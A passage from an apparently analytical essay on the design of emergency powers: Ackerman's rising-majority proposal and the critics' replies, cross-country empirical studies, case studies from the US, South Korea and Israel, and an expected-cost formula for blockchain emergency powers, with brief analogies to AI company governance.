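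| First vote | Two or three months | Majority | 50 |
| Second vote | Two months | 60% | 41 |
| Third vote | Two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every later vote | Two months | 80% | 21 |

The emergency reaches the 80% stage after six to eight months. If it then lapses, the government cannot declare a new one with a bare majority, because the required majority comes down as gradually as it went up, from 80% to 70% after two months and so on. Ackerman did not insist on these numbers, writing in a version for The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

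Finland requires a five-sixths vote to skip the waiting period for a constitutional amendment, because an amendment lasts. Ackerman's proposal sets a very low threshold for emergency measures at first, when little is known and delay could be deadly, and its highest threshold for later renewals. The threshold can start low because the measures expire unless the legislature renews them.

He also expected the rule to change how politicians behave. Legislators who dislike the emergency could support it at first, when opposing it would only make them look weak. Having proved their loyalty, they could vote against a later renewal. A president who knew he would soon need the opposition's votes would use his powers more carefully from the start.

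Ackerman cited a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as evidence that enough legislators might resist. It showed that 115 members of the House of Representatives sided with the ACLU on 80% of the votes it scored. Once a renewal needs 80% support, 88 of the 435 House members could block it. But a member who votes for civil liberties on an ordinary bill might not do so after a second attack.

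If each renewal of an emergency needs a larger majority than the last, the government has a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, since one sympathetic victim could turn the next vote against it. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency and give the committees immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three of its members to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose one. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal, in secret if necessary. After the emergency ended, an inquiry controlled by the opposition would have a year to publish its findings.

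A fixed end date would be simpler. Under Poland's constitution, as Ackerman describes it, the president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and extend it once, for 60 more, with parliament's consent. The emergency must then end even if the danger continues, as Balancer's pause windows did. Ackerman thought that this strict limit would tempt a government to break the law. Requiring a rising majority for extensions avoids this problem, but only if the opposition acts in good faith. With 80% required, a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency that was still necessary, or demand favours in return for extending it.

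Ackerman saw no hope of a constitutional amendment in the United States and proposed a statute instead. But if only a statute requires a larger majority for each renewal, a later Congress and president could repeal that requirement by the usual procedure just when it began to constrain them. An expiry rule is reliable only if changing it is harder than renewing the emergency.

### Three laws in force

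When Ackerman wrote, South Africa's constitution was the only one he knew of with a rising majority. Section 37 raises the required vote once, from a majority to 60%. The table compares it with article 16 of the French constitution, as amended in 2008, and with Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an ordinary statute.

| | Trigger | Duration | Renewal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, section 37 | War, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and a declaration is necessary to restore peace and order | 21 days | Up to three months at a time after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and later ones need 60% | Courts can rule on the declaration, each extension and any measure taken under them |
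| France, article 16 | A serious and immediate threat to the nation's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments interrupts the regular working of the public authorities | No fixed limit | None needed | After 30 days, the head of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days it must examine this itself. It gives a public opinion |
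| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act | An event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security, and existing law may be too slow or too weak | At most 30 days. Regulations lapse earlier, seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament, unless both houses approve | Ministers can make new regulations, which both houses must approve again | Parliament can amend or cancel the regulations, and courts can strike them down |

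South Africa's 60% rule limits a governing party only when other parties hold enough seats to block it. Ackerman noted that the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats at the last election before he wrote, well above the 240 needed to extend an emergency alone. The clause has not been amended since, but the party won only 159 seats in 2024 and would now need votes from other parties.

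The French president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council before using emergency powers under article 16, but none of them can block the decision. Parliament meets automatically, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while the powers are in use. A review by the council, added in 2008, puts pressure on a president who keeps these powers too long, because the council would announce that the conditions for them no longer existed. But its opinion does not end the emergency. France's highest administrative court ruled in 1962 that it could not review the decision to invoke article 16.

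Ministers in Britain can use emergency regulations to do almost anything that an act of Parliament can. However, the regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act or the part of the Civil Contingencies Act that limits the emergency powers. Ministers therefore cannot use them to abolish the 30-day limit on the regulations or the requirement that Parliament vote on them. Parliament could still repeal either rule by passing an ordinary law.

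None of the three relies on the definition of an emergency alone. Ackerman argued against doing so because a president can always find clever lawyers to say that the facts meet the definition. He thought definitions help mainly when the government must keep returning to a legislature, where doubtful members can vote no on the grounds that the facts don't meet the definition.

### Does a special regime make things worse?

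Tribe and Gudridge (2004) replied to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, published in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*. They doubted that counterterrorism needed brief, sweeping powers. Much of the useful work is dull and continuous, such as translating intercepted messages and matching one agency's records with another's. That work calls for narrow, lasting powers rather than the broad, temporary ones Ackerman proposed.

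They also thought that politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency once the law allowed it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack did not qualify. If each emergency lasted six months and attacks came every five years, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. After several declarations that looked unnecessary in hindsight, the public might stop finding them reassuring and start to think they were for show.

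Ackerman saw part of this danger, writing of officials and emergency powers, "If you build it, they will come." The rising majority he proposed applies to continuing an emergency, so it does little to prevent an unnecessary one from starting. But his proposal does require an actual attack first, so a rumour or a warning would not be enough.

Tribe and Gudridge objected to emergency law mainly because they feared that a separate emergency regime would set aside what courts had learned from past crises when a country needed it most. Over many years, judges have worked out ways to argue about the limits of government power, including in cases about suspected communists during the Cold War. Tribe and Gudridge also feared that a separate regime would make it easier to forget the wrongs that the government had committed and justified.

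Ackerman's best answer is that courts do not keep ordinary law intact in a crisis either. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges give way during an emergency, regret it, and spend decades restoring the old limits. That may work if serious crises come once or twice in a lifetime. But if another attack comes before judges have restored those limits, they may build on the bad decision instead of correcting it.

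Officials can also stretch ordinary law without declaring an emergency. Cole (2004) recalls in *The Priority of Morality* that after September 11, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced a campaign of preventive detention and promised to use every available law, just as Robert Kennedy would have arrested a gangster for spitting on the sidewalk. A country without a formal emergency regime may therefore get emergency measures anyway, with no expiry date. Neither side had much evidence about which danger is greater. Tribe and Gudridge admitted that their doubts about public reassurance were as speculative as Ackerman's hopes for it.

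### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), wanted to keep emergency measures out of the law altogether. He argued that a government that says it follows its normal rules in every crisis is either naive or pretending. But he thought bending the rules was also dangerous, because the new powers spread into normal times. People accept such powers because they expect a clear boundary between emergency and normal life, which Gross thought usually breaks down.

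Under one proposal, an official who believes the nation's safety requires an illegal act may commit it but must then admit it publicly. The people decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official responsible, which could mean prosecution or having to compensate the victims. Because the official can't know the decision in advance, he has a strong reason to act only when the need is great.

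*Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* connects this model to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who thought that rulers sometimes had to act outside the law or against it. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861 when he suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, without first asking Congress. He argued that the emergency required it, and Congress passed a law authorising suspension in 1863.

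Gross's model is attractive because it leaves the law unchanged. If a court declares an emergency measure legal, a later government can rely on the ruling. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in his dissent in *Korematsu*, comparing the principle the court had approved to a loaded weapon, ready for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. If the government had acted without the court's approval, it would have done the same injustice to the people it removed from their homes, but it would have left no such precedent.

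Ackerman replied that officials who may break the law in a panic have a reason to prolong it. They would also be seeking approval from a frightened public, most of whom may have lost nothing if the measures fell on an unpopular minority. Gross's model also depends on officials admitting what they did, and those who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. Gross expressly left it to later work to define when officials should act illegally, so his proposal has a procedure for judging them afterwards but almost no test for when to act.

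The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus takes nearly the opposite view. According to Poole (2008), he considers an emergency measure illegitimate if it does not fit the basic principles of the rule of law, however exceptional the circumstances. This gives courts a firm standard, but they must apply it when they are most likely to defer to the government.

### Leaving it to the executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule thought that courts were right to defer to the executive in emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argued that a government has to trade some liberty for security when a threat grows, and that judges are badly placed to correct the balance because the executive has more information and can act faster. A judge who blocks a necessary measure may not learn that it was necessary until people have died. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they extended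 this argument into a broader defence of executive action with little interference from judges or legislators.

Posner and Vermeule also challenged two assumptions behind Ackerman's proposal. The first, which critics of emergency powers often make, is that frightened officials make bad decisions. Fear can also make people face a danger they had ignored. Tribe and Gudridge used this argument against Ackerman, saying that if the government calms the public too well, it loses some of the pressure to fix what went wrong. The second assumption is that liberties shrink a little further with every crisis. Posner and Vermeule doubted this because they saw no convincing reason why a government that tightens its rules in an emergency could not relax them afterwards.

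The case for deferring to the executive is strongest in the first hours, when even Ackerman would let it act alone. The case weakens as others have time to learn the facts. The executive also knows more partly because it decides what judges and legislators may see. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the executive and upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction. A federal court overturned the conviction in 1983 after finding that the government had withheld from the justices evidence that undermined its claim of military necessity.

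*The Bound Executive* (2021) examined how countries responded to COVID-19 in 2020 and found that checks and balances had continued to work to a considerable extent. Regional and local governments, for example, pushed back against central authorities and helped shape the response. These findings count against the claims that nobody can restrain the executive in a crisis and that governments must choose between an unrestrained executive and a paralysed one.

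But a pandemic develops over weeks, and hospitals, regions and scientists all hold part of the information. *The Bound Executive* argues that theories of emergency power have generalised too much from national security crises, and that different kinds of emergency need different kinds of government. The pandemic evidence therefore does not settle what courts should do about a secret plot that may succeed within days, when the executive's own agencies are the source of nearly all the information.

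## Have legal limits on emergency powers held?

Ackerman and his critics argued mainly from a few crises in a few countries. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt instead compared emergency declarations across most of the world with what each country's constitution allows.

### Scoring a constitution

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* builds an index from 351 constitutions, some no longer in force. It scores each constitution on six questions, converts the answers to a scale from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits), and combines them with equal weight.

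| Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Who can declare an emergency? | The legislature or a court | The government or its head |
| Who must approve it? | The legislature or a court | Nobody |
| What can justify it? | Only war or natural disaster | Internal security or general danger |
| Can the government dissolve parliament? | No | Yes |
| Can it suspend basic rights? | None | All |
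| Can it censor the media and take property without due compensation? | Neither | Both |

The first three questions measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the last three measure what the government gains by declaring one. Ghana's 1957 constitution scored 0.14, its 1969 replacement scored 0.51, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Democracies and dictatorships both averaged 0.31, so one can tell little about how free a country is from the wording of its emergency clause.

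None of the index's six questions covers how long an emergency may last or who reviews it afterwards, so the index cannot be used to test Ackerman's rising majority or any other rule about expiry. It also leaves out ordinary statutes, which established democracies mostly rely on. Time limits have become more common, at least on paper. The share of constitutions that set a fixed period and required the legislature to approve an extension rose from just under 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017.

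### When governments declare emergencies, and when they break the rules

At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014 (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018, *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*). Countries without an emergency clause in their constitution declared emergencies more often than countries with one. This is some evidence against Tribe and Gudridge's fear that having a special emergency regime encourages governments to use it, although it is a simple comparison of averages.

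Governments whose constitutions made it easy to declare an emergency declared more of them after natural disasters than other governments did, but not during political turmoil. Perhaps a government that fears for its survival declares an emergency however hard the procedure is, while one facing a flood is more likely to do so if the procedure is easy.

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency after terrorist attacks but declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike the declarations. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration.

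A government can breach the legal limits on emergency powers by declaring an emergency unlawfully, exceeding its powers during one, or continuing it past its legal end. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2021), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, checked 853 declarations for all three breaches and classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Breaches were more common under autocratic governments, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. The rest of the declarations were not necessarily justified, since a government can follow every rule and still declare an unnecessary emergency.

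In the published version of the study, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) reported that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be partly because each extra requirement is one more that a government can fail to meet. But the 2021 version also found more breaches where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency, even though a longer list should make it easier to stay within the law. A government with many lawful grounds for declaring emergencies may get used to declaring them.

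Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. A country's good record in ordinary times was therefore a poor guide to whether its government would follow the emergency rules in 2020 and 2021.

### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

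Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, found that the more powers a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of a given severity. This association surprised them, and it runs counter to the usual argument that emergency powers save lives.

The data cover 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each for one country in a year when it had a sizeable disaster. The two economists measured a disaster's severity by the number of people affected, and adjusted for income, population, region and form of government. The power to suspend basic rights had the clearest link with deaths. They favour the explanation that governments use the powers for their own ends, such as silencing critics, rather than to rescue people. Rafael Trujillo, for example, became president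 of the Dominican Republic in 1930, declared martial law after a hurricane hit soon afterwards, and ruled the country until 1961.

This explanation is less convincing because the link between powers and deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If misuse of the powers were killing people, the deaths should be concentrated in the years when governments had activated them. The estimates for those years were imprecise, so the analysis could have missed a real difference. Alternatively, countries with sweeping emergency clauses may have other problems, such as poorly enforced building codes or distrusted officials, which the adjustments only partly capture.

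Although earthquakes strike more or less at random, constitutions are not randomly assigned to countries. Countries also rarely change them, so the comparison is mostly between different countries, not within the same country before and after a reform. It therefore cannot show that a narrower emergency clause would reduce deaths in, say, Hungary's next flood. It does weaken the claim that broad powers save many lives, because a large benefit should have been detectable across 122 countries. The countries most exposed to disasters had not systematically chosen broader powers, which rules out one obvious reason the comparison could have missed such a benefit.

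### How Congress lost its veto

The United States has had an expiry rule for national emergencies for half a century. According to the journalist Becky Little, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four emergencies were still in effect, including the one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis forty years earlier. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end them and control new ones.

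Under the act, a president must announce an emergency publicly, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Declaring an emergency unlocks powers in many other laws. The act itself does not define what the president may do, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a similar power, which the House of Representatives had used to overrule the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985, and ending an emergency now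 takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Congress needs two thirds of each house, including 67 of the 100 senators, to override a veto and end an emergency. A president who wants to keep one therefore needs only a little over a third of the votes in one house. Under Ackerman's rising majority, 21 senators could eventually end an emergency.

The first serious test came in 2019. Congress had refused Donald Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to get it from other budgets. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that there was no sudden crisis at the border. Both houses voted to end the emergency, which would have been enough under the original act, and twelve senators from Trump's party joined the majority. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes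 to override him.

Until then, presidents had mostly limited their own use of emergency powers. Excluding economic sanctions, which make up most of the total, Goitein counts only five declarations before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. An analysis of Brennan Center data reported by *The Spokesman-Review* (2025) found an average of about seven declarations of all kinds per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025. Trump then made nine between January and July 2025.

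According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), 38 national emergencies were in effect in February 2021. By June 2026 there were at least 45, according to the list in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Most of the long-running ones freeze the property of foreign officials, armed groups or criminals, so the total doesn't measure abuse. But it does show that a yearly expiry does little to end emergencies when the person who holds the power can renew it alone.

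The rule still ends emergencies that nobody wants to continue. The 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed because no one renewed it. But missing the deadline can have little effect. An emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the government has kept renewing it since. Congress has ended one emergency, the one over COVID-19, with a resolution in April 2023. It could do so because President Biden signed the resolution.

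### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and the trade deficit, and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency that comes largely from abroad. Small businesses and a group of states sued and won in the lower courts, but those rulings were on hold during the appeals, so the government kept collecting the tariffs.

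On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise any tariffs. The majority reasoned that tariffs are a tax, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that the act lists many things a president may do to imports without mentioning duties. No earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs. In a passage that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that courts should read emergency statutes more generously than others. He warned that on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the power.

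The review worked, but it took more than a year from the first tariff order. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) reports that importers had by then paid an estimated total of more than $200 billion. The Court left open whether and how the government must refund the money. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs with a few extra procedural steps. Trump turned to one of those statutes the same day, a trade law that caps such tariffs at 15% and 150 days, limits that the power he had lost did not have.

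The Court ruled on what the president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether an emergency existed. On 24 March, a month after losing the case, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable national emergency. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so a majority is 151 votes, however many members are present.

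Opposition parties held 192 seats in the assembly and had blocked much of President Yoon Suk Yeol's programme. On the night of 3 December 2024, he accused them of paralysing the state and siding with North Korea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 22:27 | After a cabinet meeting of a few minutes, Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| About 22:50 | Police start closing the gates of the assembly. They briefly let members in after 23:00, then shut the gates again |
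| 23:00 | A military decree takes effect that bans all political activity, including the assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| About 23:50 | Helicopters begin landing special forces in the assembly grounds |
| About 00:35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have barricaded the doors with furniture |
| About 00:48 | The speaker, Woo Won-shik, opens the session |
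| About 01:00 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. Soldiers soon begin to leave |
| About 04:30 | Yoon announces that he will comply, and the cabinet approves the withdrawal |

The written limits on declaring martial law did not prevent the declaration that night. There was no war, and the cabinet, which the constitution requires the president to consult, could not stop him. The limit on continuing martial law did work. The assembly could vote to end it without proving that there was no emergency or waiting for a court, and once it had voted, the president was legally required to lift martial law.

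But the vote depended on enough members reaching the chamber. Woo, who was 67, climbed over a fence to get in. So did the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who filmed himself and called on the public to come. Crowds got in the way of soldiers and vehicles. If 40 of the 190 members had failed to reach the chamber, the motion could not have passed, even if everyone inside had supported it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the members dragged out, and he did not carry out the order. The opposition's large majority also helped, because a president whose own party held half the seats might not have needed soldiers to stop the motion.

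Removing Yoon also depended on individuals. Impeachment takes 200 votes. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because nearly all of his party walked out. The second passed a week later with 204 votes. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. They found that no national emergency had existed and that he had sent troops to obstruct the assembly. They credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, and he appealed.

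In July 2025 the assembly tried to make its meetings depend less on members climbing fences to get in. It amended the martial law statute to forbid soldiers and police to enter the assembly without the speaker's permission. The amendment gives a commander a clearer reason to refuse an order to enter, but it still depends on the commander refusing. If a body can end an emergency only by meeting in one building, someone abusing emergency powers can block it by closing that building. A safety board whose members could halt an AI company's emergency measure only through the company's own accounts would have much the same weakness, because the company could disable those accounts.

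### Israel's permanent emergency

Yoon's emergency lasted six hours. Israel's has been in force since 19 May 1948, five days after the country declared independence, when it was at war with its neighbours.

Israel's state of emergency had no end date for almost half a century. Since the 1990s, a basic law with constitutional status has limited each declaration to one year unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, votes to extend it, which it has done every time. The extensions are lawful, and Israel has faced wars and attacks throughout. But the required majority does not grow as the years pass, and legislators vote on whether to continue the emergency in general, not on each power that depends on it.

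Many government powers depend on Israel's state of emergency. A 1979 law that allows detention without trial applies only during a state of emergency, and so does a 1957 law that lets ministers control the supply of goods and services. If the Knesset let the emergency lapse, these laws would immediately stop applying, including parts that few people object to, so renewal is the safe choice every year, even for a legislator who would not declare an emergency today.

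The Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court in 1999 to end the state of emergency. The court dismissed the petition in 2012, noting that the government had begun, though slowly, to separate ordinary laws from the emergency. In 2016 the Knesset replaced some of the emergency legislation with a permanent counterterrorism law, which reduced dependence on the emergency by making some of its powers part of normal law.

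Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls the general pattern an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how, but not enough about how it ends. Israel's law does set an end date, but too much else would end on the same day. The American sanctions are similar, since letting the Iran emergency lapse could release property that the government has frozen for decades. An expiry date is more credible when each measure has its own, because legislators can then drop the measures they no longer want without losing the rest.

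### Skipping the comment period

These cases concern power over whole countries. American administrative law offers the closest evidence on agencies that want to change a safety rule early, as the safety committee could in the 14-day example. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally take comments on a draft rule, then publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

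An agency can skip both waiting periods for "good cause". To skip public comment, it must find that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publish its reasons with the rule. The agency makes this finding without needing anyone else's approval, and a court will review it only if someone with a stake in the rule sues.

Agencies often use the good cause exception. In December 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on rules published from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had issued about 35% of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and about 44% of other rules without first publishing a draft for comment. Among the rules issued without a draft, they cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others, so they used the exception for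 roughly 27% of the rules in each category.

Many of these rules did not respond to an emergency in any ordinary sense, though many were not abuses of the exception either. Sometimes Congress had already dictated what a rule must contain, so comments could have changed little, and sometimes it had set a deadline too short for the full procedure. But the exception covers a quarter of all cases, so it has become one of the normal ways of making rules.

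The GAO also examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a draft. Agencies invited comments on 77 of them after issuing them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those 77. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. Late review was therefore useful, but an agency whose rule was already in force could ignore it.

In a memorandum on 9 April 2025, Trump directed agencies to identify regulations that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal the plainly unlawful ones without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allowed. The argument was that comments are "unnecessary" when the law leaves an agency no choice. That holds if the rule is unlawful, but this is often disputed, and the agency that wants the repeal would decide the question without hearing the other side.

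The federal appeals court in Washington had rejected a similar argument in 1982. An energy regulator had revoked a rule without taking comments and claimed it could do so because the rule was defective. The court replied that any agency could then avoid taking comments by admitting that its own rule was defective. Judges have generally read the exception narrowly and wanted evidence of urgency beyond the agency's own claim.

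The same court suspended another rushed rule in November 2025, by two votes to one. About six weeks earlier, the Department of Transportation had stopped many immigrants from getting or renewing commercial driving licences, citing road safety. The rule took effect immediately, and the department had not taken comments first. The majority thought that the department had probably failed to follow the required procedure and had not explained how the rule would make roads safer. The rule was a new restriction, not a repeal, so the case did not directly test the memorandum's argument. The department reviewed the comments and issued a final rule in February 2026 that kept the main restrictions.

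## Can the right balance of speed and delay be calculated?

An agency that skips public comment is betting that waiting would do more harm than the mistakes that comments might have caught. Elem and Talmon tried to turn the same kind of bet into arithmetic for blockchains. Their formula puts an expected cost on each way of organising an emergency power, so that a designer can choose the cheapest:

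*expected cost = standing cost + the sum over all threats of probability × (time to contain × damage rate + disruption)*

The standing cost is the harm that comes from having the power, whether or not anyone uses it, and is mainly lost trust. The probability is the chance that a given threat occurs during the period, such as a year. Time to contain multiplied by the damage rate gives the harm the threat does before somebody stops it. Disruption is the harm the emergency measure itself does, such as locking out honest customers.

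Putting emergency power in fewer hands shortens the time needed to contain a threat but increases the protocol's ongoing drawbacks. A protocol with no emergency power avoids most of those drawbacks, but it cannot contain a threat until the waiting period is over.

### Who acted, and how well it worked

Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by scope and by authority. The scope can be a whole network, one asset, one protocol, one module (a single function, such as lending) or one account. The authority can be a small set of key holders, a delegated body such as a security council, or a vote of the whole community. The type of authority matters to the people involved. When the exchange Bybit listed the VeChain blockchain as having hidden freezing powers, VeChain objected that its blocklist rested on a community vote.

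Of their 705 incidents, Elem and Talmon set aside 104 that no emergency power could have stopped, including frauds and the collapse of the exchange FTX. Those 104 account for just over seven eighths of all the money lost. The other 601 cost $9.6 billion, and fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of that. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of the 601. The 52 verified cases break down as follows:

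| Who acted | Verified cases | Median time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last column does not show that votes are the best way to stop an attack. Each case gets a success score, apparently based on the share of the money that people saved or recovered, and in at least two of the five cases somebody else had contained the harm before the vote. On the Sui network in May 2025, validators froze $162 million of a $220 million theft by refusing to process the thief's transactions. Holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved a plan to recover the frozen money. People rarely hold such a vote once the money has gone, so the average mostly leaves out hopeless cases. Key holders, by contrast, have to respond to attacks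 of every kind, including those that end within seconds. Elem and Talmon warn that the five cases are a mixed group and that the figure does not measure containment alone.

The paper calls the delegated body the "sweet spot", but nine cases are weak evidence for that. Key holders are the fastest to act and have the worst record, so speed does not decide the outcome. The kind of attack may matter more than an extra half hour.

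The times also leave out the period between the start of an attack, when the damage begins, and the first credible alert. The $625 million theft from the Ronin network in March 2022 went unnoticed for six days. A committee that can act in 30 minutes is of little use when detection takes that long, so the formula needs to include the whole interval from attack to response.

Measures limited to an account or module did slightly better than those covering a protocol or network. Their average success was 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for the broader measures, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 114. These differences are small, but they suggest that a designer can choose a narrow power without giving up much protection.

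### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a system faces a 20% chance of an emergency each year. The harm grows by $10 million an hour up to $100 million, which is all there is to lose, and stopping it causes $1 million of disruption.

| Who can act | Time to contain | Standing cost per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 0.5 hours | $5 million | $6.2 million |
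| Council | 1.25 hours | $2 million | $4.7 million |
| Community vote | 72 hours | $0.2 million | $20.4 million |

For the council, 1.25 hours of damage costs $12.5 million, and disruption adds $1 million, making $13.5 million. Multiplying by 0.2 gives $2.7 million, and the standing cost of $2 million brings the total to $4.7 million. The vote takes so long that the system loses the full $100 million.

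The answer depends on how fast the harm grows. Below about $130,000 an hour, the vote is cheapest, because little is lost in three days. The council is cheapest between that level and $20 million an hour, and the key holders are cheapest above that.

The vote becomes the cheapest option again when harm exceeds about $152 million an hour. At that rate, $76 million is lost before the key holders act. Saving the other $24 million once every five years is worth $4.8 million a year, which equals the extra standing cost of having key holders instead of a vote. If the harm is faster, key holders save less than that extra cost.

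These boundaries shift with the inputs. If emergencies are twice as likely, key holders become worthwhile at $10 million an hour instead of $20 million. The standing cost matters just as much and is harder to measure. Elem and Talmon calculate it from a protocol's market value, a discount for distrust, and the tone of online posts about interventions, which software scores from −1 to +1. The average over 271 posts was 0.028, almost neutral. Posts about StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens scored 0.210 and posts about Aave scored −0.201. Other things being equal, that difference makes the standing cost about 50% higher at Aave. But users' tone after a successful rescue is weak evidence of how they would feel after an abuse. Designers cannot estimate standing cost or disruption with much confidence, and Elem and Talmon describe both as tools for structured thinking.

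### Adding the cost of wrongful use

The formula counts abuse of the power as part of the standing cost, so a designer can't see what a safeguard against abuse is worth. Adding a separate term for abuse, equal to the yearly probability of wrongful use multiplied by the harm it would do, would fix this. The standing cost must then cover only distrust and running costs, or abuse would be counted twice.

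Suppose, again for illustration, that the yearly chance of wrongful use is 5% for the key holders, 2% for the council and 0.5% for the vote, and that each wrongful use costs $100 million. The table shows the expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, before and after adding the new term.

| Damage per hour | Key holders | Council | Community vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5.2 → 10.2 | 2.3 → 4.3 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
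| $10 million | 6.2 → 11.2 | 4.7 → 6.7 | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| $30 million | 8.2 → 13.2 | 9.7 → 11.7 | 20.4 → 20.9 |

Once abuse is counted, the slower body does better in both cases. The vote beats the council at $200,000 an hour, and the council beats the key holders at $30 million an hour.

Narrowing the council's power can achieve more than slowing it down. If the council could only pause the system, and a wrongful pause cost $5 million, abuse would add $100,000 a year to the council's cost instead of $2 million. A power to change rules raises the cost of abuse, because a bad rule can do more harm than the emergency would have done. If delay costs $10 million an hour, the vote becomes cheaper than the council once a wrongful use costs more than about $1.05 billion.

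### Where the formula breaks down

Elem and Talmon treat disruption as a one-time cost that does not grow with the length of a halt. They worried that otherwise a three-day vote would look 144 times as disruptive as a 30-minute decision by key holders. But they confuse the time people take to order a halt with the time the halt lasts. Customers of an AI service would suffer far more from a week without it than from an hour.

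Their suggested way of estimating disruption makes the problem worse. It starts from a protocol's daily trading volume divided by 1,440, the number of minutes in a day, so it counts only one minute of trading however long the halt lasts. Pricing disruption by the hour would be better and would also show the value of an expiry date. At $100,000 an hour, ending a halt after a day instead of a week saves $14.4 million.

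For AI, the damage rate is the least reliable input. People can count stolen money hour by hour, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model that helps someone design a weapon, where one answer might cause all the harm and the victims might appear months later. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) build a much more elaborate model of harm from AI agents (AI systems that take actions on their own). They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

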